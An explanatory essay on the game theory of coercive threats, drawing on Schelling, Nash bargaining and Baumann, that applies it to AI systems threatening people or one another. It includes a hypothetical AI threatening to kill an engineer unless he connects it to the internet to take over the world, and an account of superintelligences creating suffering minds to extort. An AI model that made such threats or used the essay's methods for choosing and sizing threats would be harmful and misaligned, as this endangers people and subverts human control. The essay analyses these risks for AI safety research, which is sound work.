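# Why coercive threats between AI systems aim at whatever victims most disvalue

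## What a coercive threat is and how it differs from cruelty

In a coercive threat, one agent announces that it will cause some harm unless another agent does as it asks. Kidnappers, ransomware gangs and states with nuclear weapons all make such threats. Researchers who study the long-run risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that powerful AI systems will make them too, against people or each other, and that the harms could be far worse than any a human extortionist could cause. An AI system would not have to be cruel to make such threats. A threat works only if the target thinks refusing would be worse than complying, so an agent that makes threats has a reason to find out what its target most wants to avoid, even if it doesn't want that outcome for its own sake.

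### The parts of a threat

The *threatener* is the agent that announces the harm, and the *victim* is the agent that must decide whether to meet the *demand*. The victim may not be physically harmed. When a kidnapper telephones a mother for money, she is the victim because she must decide whether to pay. Her child is the *hostage*, a being whose suffering or death the kidnapper threatens because the victim cares about it. A person, a government or a computer program is an agent if it chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes and avoid others.

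In economics, an outcome's *utility* to an agent is a number that is higher the more the agent prefers that outcome. *Disvalue* is how bad an outcome is by the agent's standards, and it need not involve pain. A common example in writing about AI is a machine that wants only to make paperclips. Harm to humans is not bad in itself by the machine's standards, so coercing it would require threatening its paperclips.

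Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing large-scale suffering, illustrates this with a toy case in *Factors of extortion scenarios* and works out the payoffs in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, but pressing it would cost her $500. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

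| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

For simplicity, Baumann ignores any downsides to Alice of making the threat, such as the effort of preparing it or damage to her reputation. Bob must also trust that Alice will leave the button alone once he has paid. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, that every working threat includes such an assurance, because someone who expects to die whatever he does has no reason to comply.

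*Credibility* is the degree to which Bob believes that Alice would press the button if he refused. Paying costs him $1,000 and the button would cost him $10,000, so if he considers only this exchange, he is better off paying whenever he thinks the chance of her pressing is above one in ten. But once Bob has refused, Alice can no longer get the $1,000, and pressing would cost her $500, so a selfish Alice wouldn't press. If Bob can work this out, he will refuse, and if Alice can work out that he will, she has no reason to threaten him.

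Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, set out the same difficulty with a small game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. Threats are implausible as a rule, he observed, because they are costly to carry out. He listed four ways round the problem. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses if he backs down, keep the victim guessing about what would be rational for him, or appear to be irrational. (Hitler, in Ellsberg's view, did not need to pretend.)

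Binding oneself is the simplest form of *commitment*, a step that ties an agent to a later action it might otherwise not want to take. Suppose Alice wires her button to a timer that only Bob's payment can stop. Bob is now certain to lose $10,000 if he refuses. Alice gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he does not, so the timer is a good bet for her only if the chance of his paying is better than one in three. If he refuses, the result is a *carried-out threat*, which leaves Bob with nothing and Alice $500 poorer.

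Baumann offers three rules of thumb for when extortion is likely to work. The threatener should stand to gain more than it stands to lose, as Alice does with $1,000 to gain and $500 to lose. The demand should be small compared with the additional amount the victim would lose by refusing, here $1,000 compared with $9,000. Carrying out the threat should also hurt the victim much more than the threatener, and Alice's button costs her victim twenty times what it costs her. Baumann doesn't prove these rules, and the third is open to question. The game-theory notes *Credible commitments* disprove the common claim that a credible threat has to hurt its target more than it hurts whoever carries it out. Baumann sees no fundamental obstacle to a threat that hurts both sides equally, but he doubts that it would work.

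The victim must also have something the threatener can use. In another of Baumann's variations, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice's button would annul the degree and erase his memory of it. Bob would presumably hate that, but he has nothing to hand over, so Alice has no reason to threaten him.

### Extortion, trade and retaliation

Once Alice has made her threat, she and Bob are in much the same position as a buyer and a seller haggling over a price. Any payment between nothing and $10,000 would leave both of them better off than if Alice pressed the button. Baumann accepts that extortion and ordinary bargaining have the same structure in this respect. They differ in where the two sides would have stood if nobody had proposed anything.

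He defines *trade* as a change in what both sides do that leaves each better off than this default. In *extortion*, one side threatens to make the other worse off than the default unless it gets something, and carrying out the threat usually hurts the threatener too. *Retaliation* also hurts both sides, but it comes only in response to harmful or uncooperative behavior by the other side. A *counterthreat* is retaliation that the victim holds ready. For example, Bob might have his own button, which he will press if Alice presses hers.

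So much depends on the default, which Baumann admits is a vague notion. Suppose Alice runs a pump that keeps Bob's field dry, and tells him she will switch it off unless he pays her $1,000 a year. She is extorting him if she needs the pump for her own field and would have kept it running anyway. But if she has no use for it, the fuel costs her $500 and she was about to switch it off, she is selling him a service. Her words and the consequences for Bob are the same in both cases.

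*Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, defines extortion relative to a default outcome. Surrender has to be the best outcome for the extorter and worse than the default for the victim, and carrying out the threat has to be worse for the extorter than either backing down or the default. Without an agreed default, nobody can check whether surrender leaves the victim worse off.

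Baumann mentions that the default could be defined as what an agent would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. This definition classifies the two pumps correctly but does less well with laws that punish people for failing to help in an emergency. A pure egoist would walk past an accident, so by this definition the law extorts help from him, yet most people regard such laws as legitimate. Baumann adds that one could just as well describe the arrangement as a trade.

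The baseline could instead be what the threatener has done in the past or what it owes the victim, and these can give different verdicts on the same act. If Alice's family has run the pump for free for thirty years, a baseline of custom makes her demand extortion even when she gains nothing from burning the fuel. Alice can also manipulate a baseline of self-interest. If she sells her own field in the spring, she has no use for the pump by autumn, and her demand passes for an honest offer. Any agent that means to refuse extortion and accept trade will face this problem, because the other side has an incentive to disguise extortion as trade.

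People condemn extortion but tolerate retaliation, even though both involve deliberate harm. Baumann thinks they do so for practical reasons, because most agents are worse off in a world where extortion succeeds, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep them cooperating. Unlike a good bargain, which encourages more trade, giving in to extortion encourages more threats.

### Malice, indifference and leverage

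A powerful agent might cause extreme suffering out of malice, because it wants the suffering. It might also do so out of indifference, because it wants something else and doesn't care that suffering comes with it, as happens in factory farming. A coercive threat is a case of a third motive, leverage, in which the agent doesn't want the suffering itself but uses it to influence someone who cares about it.

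In his account of war, Schelling distinguished coercion from malice. He argued that if the enemy's pain were our greatest delight, we would simply inflict it. Coercion becomes possible when the pain gives the threatener little satisfaction compared with what the victim can do for the threatener. He illustrated the difference with two strategies attributed to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan exterminated the people he conquered, on the theory that they could never be friends. Later, he forced captives, including children and aged fathers, to march ahead of his army, where they would die first if the defenders resisted. Extermination did not require knowing what anyone cared about, but the captives were useful only because the defenders cared about them. Schelling therefore held that a coercer must know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him".

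Agents with these motives also respond differently to what the victim does. Compliance gives a malicious agent no reason to stop. An indifferent agent does the same damage whether or not anyone minds. An agent seeking leverage chooses which harm to threaten based on how much the victim cares about it, but would rather not inflict it, because a successful threat doesn't have to be carried out. Such a threat can therefore cause no suffering if it works, but if it fails, a hostage may suffer as much as they would at the hands of a sadist.

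Baumann illustrates the difference with a speculative example. An AI system needs internet access to take over the world. It tells Bob, now an engineer on the project, that if he refuses to connect it, it will find another way and kill him once it has won. If the AI cares only about leverage, Bob has some reason to doubt the threat, because hurting him after it has won would gain it nothing further. He could more easily believe a malicious AI, but he would also have less reason to help it, since it might hurt him anyway.

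The largest harms of this sort fall under *s-risk*, short for suffering risk. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define it as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far. Suffering could reach this scale because a spacefaring civilisation might support a vast number of minds; they cite a published estimate of 10^25 for a single star. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* divides s-risks by the origin of the suffering. In incidental s-risks it is an unintended consequence of some large project, in natural s-risks it arises without any agent's intervention, and in agential s-risks intelligent beings cause it intentionally.

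S-risks that result from indifference are incidental, while those that result from malice are agential. Baumann also classes threats as agential, which seems right because a threatener that carries out its threat hurts the hostage deliberately, even if it does so to get its way. DiGiovanni says an AI could be willing to create vast suffering as a means to its goals without "wanting" it. He also concedes that the worst s-risks look much less likely than human extinction.

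Keeping sadists away from powerful technology would not stop other agents from using suffering as leverage. Making an AI care about suffering is the obvious way to address indifference, but it may give those agents a way to threaten it. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem for a safety measure they otherwise favour, a simple fallback goal that takes over if an AI's main goal fails certain safety checks. If the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, and several superintelligent systems shared the world, the others might find it worthwhile to produce suffering on a huge scale just to force concessions from the AI with that goal.

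### Where the idea came from

The study of threats as a kind of bargaining took shape during the Cold War. In March 1959 Ellsberg gave six public lectures, titled *The art of coercion*, at the Lowell Institute in Boston. He repeated two of them in Henry Kissinger's Harvard seminar, according to a chronology from the American Mathematical Society. RAND, a defence research institute, published the lecture on blackmail in 1968, two years after Schelling's chapter, and neither man was writing about machines.

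The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied the idea to artificial minds in one sentence of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, at the end of a passage on "mind crime", his term for wrongs against conscious beings that exist only inside a computer. Most of the passage concerns an AI that simulates people to study them and then destroys the simulations. Bostrom then adds that a superintelligence might "threaten to mistreat, or commit to reward, sentient simulations" in order to blackmail or incentivise outside agents. This covers bribes as well as threats, and he does not argue the point further. Katja Grace's summary of the chapter in *Superintelligence 12*, written for an online reading group in December 2014, reduces the remark to the word "blackmail" and a pointer to the philosopher Adam Elga.

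Sotala and Gloor treated extortion as a separate route to disaster. Their list of ways mind crime could come about has one entry for indifference and another for extortion, in which a superintelligence in conflict with an actor that disvalues suffering creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort that actor. They also discussed a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, to build AI systems that never represent human values in full, which they thought would make extortion through suffering less likely. They called for research on extortion in economics, game theory and decision theory.

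In the posts grouped under *Threats* on his website, Baumann discusses when extortion benefits the threatener and what would reduce that benefit. One post proposes surrogate goals, which are harmless extra goals meant to draw threats away from an agent's real ones. In the Alice and Bob example, he fixed the size of the threat in advance. He suspected that a threatener free to choose would not always pick the largest harm available, because bigger threats take more resources to carry out, but he had no formal account of how it would choose.

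## How bargaining theory leads a selfish agent to minimise its victim's utility

In 1953, the mathematician John Nash worked out how a threatener would choose its threat. Under his assumptions, a selfish agent chooses the threat that would leave it furthest ahead of its victim if the two sides failed to agree. If carrying out any of several harms would leave the agent equally well off, it threatens the one its victim disvalues most.

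### Nash's two stages

Nash began with a simpler problem in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where two people can both gain by agreeing but have to settle who gets how much. He took as given the payoffs they receive if they fail to agree, which are called the *disagreement point*. Suppose two sisters can have $100 if they agree how to divide it. If neither gets anything without an agreement, Nash's solution gives them $50 each. But suppose an aunt will give the elder sister $20 if they don't agree. Then the elder gets $60 and the younger $40, because each receives her disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining $80.

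*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended this to situations where threats can play a role. Each side chooses what it will do if they fail to agree, so the two sides compete over the disagreement point. Economists call this *variable-threat bargaining*. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) summarises it as a two-stage game.

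In the first stage, each side independently chooses a threat, the action it will take if they reach no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. If a union threatens to strike and the firm threatens to close the plant, the disagreement point is what each would have left after the strike and the closure. In the second stage, the two sides divide the gains from agreement by Nash's 1950 rule, starting from that point.

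Both sides know in advance which rule will apply in the second stage, so they choose their threats only for their effect on the settlement. An agent may therefore threaten to do something it would hate, as long as the threat moves the settlement in its favour.

### Why each side maximises the difference

The mathematics is simplest when payoffs are *transferable*, meaning that both sides measure them in something like money, which either can give to the other without loss. The two sides can then agree on the plan with the largest joint payoff, *s*, and divide it using a side payment.

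Suppose that carrying out both threats would leave the threatener with *t* and the victim with *v*. Agreement is then worth *s* − *t* − *v* more to the pair than a fight, and each side gets half of that on top of its disagreement payoff:

- The threatener receives *t* + (*s* − *t* − *v*)/2, which simplifies to (*s* + *t* − *v*)/2.
- The victim receives *v* + (*s* − *t* − *v*)/2, which simplifies to (*s* − *t* + *v*)/2.

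Neither side's choice of threat affects *s*, so the threatener wants *t* − *v* to be as large as possible and the victim wants it to be as small as possible. This is a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The mathematician John von Neumann proved that such games have a definite value when each side has a finite number of options. Here the value is a number *d* such that the threatener can keep *t* − *v* to at least *d* and the victim can keep it to at most *d*, though either may have to choose at random among several threats. The threatener ends up with (*s* + *d*)/2 and the victim with (*s* − *d*)/2.

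Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this formula to the economist Lloyd Shapley. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, found it independently and named it the *coco value*, short for "cooperative-competitive". The cooperative part is an equal share of the largest joint payoff, and the competitive part is a transfer from the side with the weaker threats to the side with the stronger ones. Kalai and Kalai also show that several other theorists' rules for bargaining with threats, which look different from Nash's, give the same answer when payoffs are transferable.

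In Kalai and Kalai's example, the threats are ordinary. Two hot-dog sellers can each go to an airport, where people will buy 40 hot dogs, or to a beach, where they will buy 100. One seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the other makes $2, and if they go to the same place they split the trade. The best joint plan sends the $1 seller to the airport and the $2 seller to the beach, for a total of $240. If they can't agree, both go to the beach, as they would have done if they had never spoken, and make $50 and $100. The settlement divides the $240 so that the $1 seller is still $50 behind. She gets $95 and her rival gets $145, after paying her $55 to stay at the airport.

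Under the formula, a bargainer gains as much by worsening its partner's outcome if talks fail as by improving its own. In another of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a manufacturer sells through a distributor but could sell to an outside buyer instead. Once the outsider's price is above the cost of production, each extra dollar the outsider would pay raises the manufacturer's share of the joint profit by 50 cents. The manufacturer would gain just as much from being able to make the distributor a dollar poorer if the talks failed. If the two cost the same, a selfish bargainer has no reason to prefer finding a better buyer to finding a better way to hurt its partner.

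An agent with *spite* wants another's loss for its own sake, even if it ends up worse off itself. If it valued each dollar the victim lost exactly as much as each dollar it gained, it would also maximise *t* − *v*, so it would make the same threats as a selfish agent. But an equal split of the gains from settling leaves the difference between the two sides unchanged, so the spiteful agent wouldn't care whether the victim paid or the fight went ahead, while the selfish agent would much rather be paid.

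### An example with three fallbacks

Suppose a threatener and a victim have nothing to gain from dealing with each other, so *s* is 0. The victim owns some equipment and protects some people. It has no threats of its own. If the victim refuses to pay, the threatener can walk away, destroy the equipment or harm the people.

| Threatener's fallback | Threatener's payoff | Victim's payoff | Difference | Victim pays |
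|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk away | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Destroy the equipment | −1 | −10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harm the people | −2 | −100 | 98 | 49 |

The victim pays half the difference between the two sides' losses. If the threatener harmed the people, it would lose 2 and the victim would lose 100, so an agreement that prevents the harm is worth 102. Each side gets half of that, which takes the threatener from −2 to 49 and the victim from −100 to −49. The threatener earns more than ten times as much by threatening the people as it could by threatening the equipment, although it would lose twice as much if it carried out the threat.

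The −100 measures how much the victim disvalues what would happen to the people, whose own suffering does not appear in the table. If the victim did not care about them at all, the payoffs for harming them would be −2 and 0, and the threatener would do better to walk away.

Now suppose that the threatener would lose 95 by harming the people. The difference falls to 5 and the payment to 2.5, so the threatener gains more by threatening the equipment, for which it still gets 4.5. The two threats yield the same payment when the threatener's loss from harming the people is 91, and above that it would switch to the equipment. A threat that would harm the threatener more than the victim has negative value, which is why Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, stress the harm that "spoilers" do to themselves.

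The model also predicts how much Bob would pay Alice not to press her button, which would destroy his $10,000 at a cost to her of $500. Pressing it would leave her with $9,500 and him with nothing. The predicted payment is half of that difference, $4,750, which is nearly five times the $1,000 she demands in Baumann's example.

Because only the difference between the two sides' payoffs matters, a threatener in this model has no reason to prefer a less destructive threat. If harming the people would also start a fire that lowered each side's payoff by another 50, the payoffs would be −52 and −150 and the payment would still be 49. Both sides would be far worse off if the talks failed, but Nash assumes the talks always succeed.

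The example also shows what information about the victim is worth. A threatener that knew only about the equipment would settle for 4.5. By learning that the victim protects people, and how much it cares about them, the threatener can raise the payment by 44.5, so it should be willing to spend up to that much on finding out. (This steps slightly outside Nash's model, in which both sides know everything about each other's preferences already.)

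The same reasoning applies to inventing new harms. Diffractor's forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* considers an option that costs its owner nothing and that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid. By the formula, having this option is worth $500. Diffractor gives the example of the torture curse from the Harry Potter books, which would earn its caster money from everyone who fears it. If agents know that they will divide gains by the coco value, each has an incentive to invent "increasingly nasty ways to hurt their foes", even though nobody intends to use them.

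### Advantages that are hard to see

It is easy to see which side has the power in the three-fallback example, but it can be much less obvious in other games. Kohlberg and Neyman give a game in which player 1 chooses a row and player 2 chooses a column. Each cell shows player 1's payoff, then player 2's.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| **Bottom** | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

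The game looks even because one good outcome favours player 1 and the other favours player 2 by the same amount, and the bad outcomes mirror each other too. Each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0 by mixing its two options in the right proportions, and neither can guarantee more. The largest joint payoff is 3, so one would expect each to get 1.5.

Player 1 alone determines the difference between the payoffs. If she chooses the top row, she finishes 1 ahead of player 2 whichever column he picks, and if she chooses the bottom row, she finishes 1 behind. Player 2's choice only determines whether both of them do well or badly. Player 1 therefore threatens to play the top row, *d* is 1, and the settlement is 2 for her and 1 for him. An agent that looked only at what each side could secure for itself would miss player 1's advantage.

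Adding people can also create power that would not exist between two. Kohlberg and Neyman consider a group in which everyone, including the regulator, gets 1 if the regulator approves and 0 otherwise. With only one other person, the regulator gains nothing by threatening to refuse, because refusing would hurt both of them equally. In a group of four, however, the regulator gets 1.5 and the others get 5/6 each, and in a very large group the regulator gets a quarter of everything the group produces.

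To work this out, Kohlberg and Neyman average over every way the group could divide into two opposing camps. The camp that includes the regulator can always refuse approval and leave everyone with 0, so it never has to end up with less than the other camp. When it is the larger camp, it can approve and end up with more. If two regulators must both approve, their positions together are worth 42% of the output of a very large group. That falls to 8.5% if either can approve alone, since each can then approve despite the other's refusal.

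### When payoffs cannot be transferred

Often the victim can't transfer utility directly. It might have to hand over computing equipment that the threatener can use only half as well, or change a policy that matters a great deal to one side and little to the other. Nash's theory also covers these cases. As Abreu and Pearce explain, the two sides settle on the feasible outcome that maximises the product of their gains over the disagreement point. With transferable payoffs, this rule reduces to the equal split.

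Suppose that the victim must give up 2 for every 1 the threatener receives, and that the threatener has again threatened to harm the people, which would leave the threatener at −2 and the victim at −100. The settlement is now 24 for the threatener and −48 for the victim. Their gains over the threatened outcome are 26 and 52, whose product is 1,352. The product would fall to 1,350 if the threatener got 25 and the victim −50, or if the threatener got 23 and the victim −46.

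The threatener still wants to hurt the victim in the disagreement point, but it now counts each unit of the victim's loss as half a unit, which can change which threat it prefers. Suppose a fallback would make the threatener lose 60 and the victim lose 100. If no payment were wasted, this threat would gain the threatener 20, half the difference between the two losses. When half of every payment is wasted, the victim's loss counts for only 50, less than the threatener's own loss of 60, so the threatener would do better to walk away. Threats that would cause the threatener only a small loss are much more likely to remain worth making, and harming the people, at a loss of 2 to the threatener, is still by far the best of the three original fallbacks.

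In these examples the rate of exchange is the same however much the victim pays. If it varies, the threatener can't rank its threats by a fixed formula, because the weight it should put on the victim's loss depends on the settlement, which depends on the threats. But the two sides still have opposite interests when they choose threats, because every settlement is efficient and so any change that makes one side better off makes the other worse off. Abreu and Pearce note that the choice of threats therefore leads to a single pair of payoffs, as it does with transferable payoffs.

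The victim may also have too little to give, and Bob with his PhD and no money is the extreme case. If payoffs are transferable but the victim has only 30 to hand over, the threatener gets 30 by threatening the people, not 49. It would also get 30 with a threat that, if carried out, would lower its own payoff by 2 and the victim's by 62, so it gains nothing by threatening a worse harm than that.

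### What the model assumes

Nash wrote that the agreement between the two sides "should be assumed to be enforceable". The threats must also be binding. Kalai and Kalai quote the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who define variable threats as threats that each side can commit itself to. Without commitment, the threatener faces the problem Ellsberg described, that carrying out a threat harms whoever made it.

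Kalai and Kalai show how much this matters with two neighbours who share a lawn. Only one of them has a working sprinkler. If she waters the lawn, she gains 1 after her costs and he gains 5. If she doesn't, they both get 0. She would water it for her own sake even if he paid nothing, but the coco value is still 3 each, so he pays her 2 because she could let the grass die. Kohlberg and Neyman discuss a similar game. They accept that such a threat isn't credible in ordinary competitive analysis, but maintain that it can't be ignored in bargaining.

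Kalai and Kalai defend the coco value on the grounds that both neighbours can make commitments. He can refuse to discuss the matter and wait for her to water. But she can walk away first, leaving her gardener irrevocable instructions to water only if he pays her $4, which would give her 5 and him 1. The coco value falls halfway between these two outcomes. They admit that it seems less reasonable if she owns the lawn and he merely enjoys looking at it. This is the problem of the default again, and Nash's model can't account for it because it doesn't distinguish between withholding a favour and doing harm.

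Kalai and Kalai present the coco value mainly as a guide for an arbitrator, not as a description of how people actually bargain. They also point out that when agents can make commitments and sign contracts, a great many settlements are possible in equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own plan. Something else has to explain why selfish agents would reach Nash's settlement in particular.

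Abreu and Pearce offer an explanation based on reputation. In their 2007 model, two players take actions that affect each other in every period while they bargain, and they can sign an enforceable contract at any time. There is a small chance that either player is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan regardless of her interests, and a rational player can pretend to be one. As that chance approaches zero, each player can secure almost what Nash's theory would give her. She does this by asking for that share in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out her Nash threat for as long as the other side holds out.

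A threatener in this position can harm the victim a little at a time until the victim gives in, so it doesn't need a machine that binds it to one terrible act. Since both players end up with nearly their full Nash payoffs, they can't lose much to fighting. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, likewise find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly than in Nash's original setting. I expect the result to matter most for harms that can be inflicted gradually, and less for a threatener with a single bomb. Both papers also rely on enforceable contracts, and rival states or AI systems may have nobody to enforce theirs.

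Nash also assumed that the two sides are equally good at bargaining, which is why they split the gains equally. Suppose instead that the threatener can get 80% of them. Even if it would lose 95 by harming the people, an agreement to prevent this is worth 195 in total, and 80% of that is 156, which leaves the threatener with 61. Threatening the equipment would bring it only 7.8, so the people are now the better target, even though the threatener's high loss from harming them made the equipment better under an equal split. If the threatener can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand and so capture all the gains, its own loss no longer affects its choice, and it chooses the threat that would leave the victim worst off.

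The theory also assumes, as Nash stated in 1950, that each side has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". A victim that could hide its concern for the people would pay 4.5 for its equipment and no more. Kalai and Kalai extend the coco value to cases in which each side has private information, but their general result requires that both sides can work out afterwards what the payoffs were. They accept that this is a severe restriction. It excludes payoffs such as how much someone enjoys owning a work of art, and it would seem to exclude how much a victim cares about a hostage. They also cite the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite, who showed that when only a manufacturer knows its costs and only a distributor knows what the product will fetch, no negotiating procedure can in general guarantee that they will trade whenever both could gain.

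In Nash's model, by contrast, the two sides always reach a settlement in the second stage, however terrible the threats they chose in the first, so no threat is ever carried out. In the three-fallback example, the victim loses 49 and the people come to no harm.

Diffractor objects that this makes the disagreement point suspect. The threatener commits to hurting the victim only because it expects the victim to give in, and it would start to regret that commitment if negotiations sometimes failed. Diffractor therefore looks for bargaining rules that give such threats less weight.

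How likely talks must be to fail before the threatener would regret its choice depends on how much utility it would lose by carrying out the threat. Suppose that talks are equally likely to fail whichever threat it makes, and that the terms of any settlement stay the same. If harming the people lowers the threatener's own utility by only 2, threatening them remains its best choice until the chance of failure reaches about 96%. At a 10% chance of failure, the threatener gains 43.9 on average, and it harms the people one time in ten.

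## When a smaller or different threat works better

A threatener can do better by threatening something its victim disvalues less if a worse harm would take many resources to carry out or the victim would doubt the threat. Neither problem arose in the example with three fallbacks, where threatening the people was the best choice even if talks often failed. Harming them took very few of the threatener's resources, and the victim never doubted that the threatener would do it.

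### Two threats compared

Suppose a threatener demands an amount *x* and threatens to cause harm *h*, measured by how much the victim disvalues it, if the victim refuses. The victim believes the threatener will carry out the threat with probability *q*. Refusing therefore brings an expected harm of *qh*, while complying means losing *x*, so the victim gains by complying only if *x* is less than *qh*.

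The threatener can't be sure what the victim will do either. Let *p* be the chance that the victim gives in, and let *c* be what the threatener loses by carrying out the threat. The threatener receives *x* with probability *p*. If the victim refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability *q* and loses *c*. On average, the threatener gains *px* − (1 − *p*)*qc*.

Now suppose the threatener wants 20 and has committed to carrying out its threat after any refusal, so *q* is 1. It can choose between two threats, with numbers invented for illustration.

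| | Small threat | Large threat |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the victim (*h*) | 40 | 400 |
| Cost of carrying it out (*c*) | 1 | 30 |
| Chance that the victim pays (*p*) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average payment | 12 | 16 |
| Average cost of carrying it out | 0.4 | 6 |
| Threatener's average gain | 11.6 | 10 |

The large threat would bring in 4 more in payments, but it would cost 5.6 more to carry out, so the threatener does better with the small one. (The large threat would also do the victim five times as much harm on average, but the threatener has no reason to count that.)

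Both harms are bigger than the demand, so a victim who understood the threat and cared only about these numbers would always pay. Real victims sometimes refuse because they misunderstand the threat, don't have the money, or place a value on not giving in that the threatener can't see.

The comparison could easily go the other way. The threatener would prefer the large threat if carrying it out cost less than 22, if it raised the chance of payment above about 83%, or if it let the threatener demand more than 22, instead of 20, without making the victim any less likely to pay. That last condition may not hold. The political scientist Todd Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that states run a greater risk of war when they demand more.

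### How large a threat needs to be

Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published 1960) that a promise has to be carried out when it succeeds, whereas a threat has to be carried out when it fails. Someone who promises more than necessary therefore has to deliver the excess, while someone who threatens more than necessary usually loses nothing, because the victim complies. Schelling gave three reasons for threatening less, even though this difference seems to favour large threats.

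One reason to choose a smaller or different threat is the cost of preparing it. If the threatener has to show the victim a weapon, and either a bomb or tear gas would be frightening enough, it should buy whichever is cheaper, which could be the bomb.

Another reason to make a smaller threat is that a threat may fail for reasons unrelated to its size. The threatener may have misjudged the victim, or its message may not have arrived. Schelling analysed this with a small game, to which one can add numbers. The threatener gets 1 if the victim gives in and 0 if the victim defies it and nothing happens. The victim gets 0 by giving in and 1 by defying the threatener safely. If the threat is carried out, each gets −9. If there is a one in five chance that the threat will fail whatever its size, a threatener committed to always punishing defiance can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, so it would do better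 to make no threat.

The threatener could instead commit to a lottery that triggers the punishment only some of the time. A chance just above one in ten is enough to make defying the threat worse for the victim, on average, than complying. The threatener's average gain is then about 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 9, or 0.62. Schelling called this a "fractional" threat. In his model, the threatener should choose the smallest chance that still persuades the victim, and scaling down the punishment itself would work equally well.

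The third reason is that a threat may be carried out by accident. A gun may go off before the robber's victim has time to comply, and a dog that bites trespassers may also bite the postman. In Schelling's example, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver, who presses the accelerator to the floor and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver has to start carrying out this threat to make it. If the car were safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to crash at sixty, he would have nothing to threaten with. He needs a speed dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but bearable to himself for a few seconds.

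These arguments change if the threatener doesn't know how determined the victim is. Schelling's lottery example implicitly divides victims into those a modest threat will move and those no available threat will move, like burglars who steal for money and burglars who steal for fun. If burglars' determination instead varies by degree, a more severe threat will deter more of them.

For example, suppose a victim who gives in pays the threatener 20 and also loses some pride or reputation. The threatener knows only that this extra loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the victim refuses, the threatener carries out the threat and loses a tenth as much as the harm it inflicts. A threat of 40 works only on the one victim in five whose extra loss is below 20, and the threatener gains 0.8 on average. A threat of 80 works on three in five, for an average gain of 8.8. A threat of 120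 works on everyone, and the threatener gains the full 20.

Raising the threat above 120 persuades no additional victims. If one threat in ten fails for some unrelated reason, a threat of 120 gains the threatener 16.8 on average, but a threat of 400 gains it only 14. A threatener unsure of the victim's resolve therefore has reason to threaten enough to move the most stubborn victim worth persuading, which may be far less than the worst it could do.

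### Baumann's three ratios

In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann expresses his rules of thumb as three ratios:

- *r*₁ is what the threatener stands to gain divided by what it stands to lose. For Alice it is 2.
- *r*₂ is what the victim loses by paying divided by the further amount it would lose if it refused and the threatener went ahead. For Bob it is about 0.11.
- *t* is the harm to the victim divided by the cost to the threatener. Alice's button has a ratio of 20.

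Baumann expects extortion to work well only if *r*₁ and *t* are above 1 and *r*₂ is below 1, and thinks one unfavourable ratio is enough to prevent it. If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, *r*₁ would be only 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, *r*₂ would be 9, and Bob would save so little by paying that he might as well refuse and risk her pressing the button.

The one-shot model helps explain the first two thresholds. If *r*₁ is above 1, a threatener that always goes ahead will profit on average as long as the victim is at least as likely to pay as to refuse. If *r*₂ is below 1, the harm is more than twice the demand, so the victim should pay if it thinks the threatener is at least as likely to go ahead as to back down. The third threshold is redundant because if the demand is larger than the threatener's cost and the harm is more than twice the demand, the harm must also be more than twice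 the cost.

Neither threat in the table comfortably passes on both ratios. The large one has an *r*₁ of 0.67, which is too low by Baumann's standard, though it still benefits the threatener because the victim is so likely to give in. The small one has an excellent *r*₁ of 20, but its *r*₂ is exactly 1. The ratios are more useful for finding a threat's weak point than for ranking threats, because they leave out how likely the victim is to give in, which depends on much besides the payoffs.

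### Counterthreats and punishment

A counterthreat makes a threat less attractive by making it more harmful for the threatener to carry out. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives Bob a button of his own, which would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If Bob is certain to press it whenever Alice presses hers, pressing her button would cost her a total of $2,500 and him $11,000. The ratio of harm to cost falls from 20 to 4.4, and *r*₁ falls from 2 to 0.4. Alice can then expect to profit only if the chance of Bob's paying is above 71%, up from 33%.

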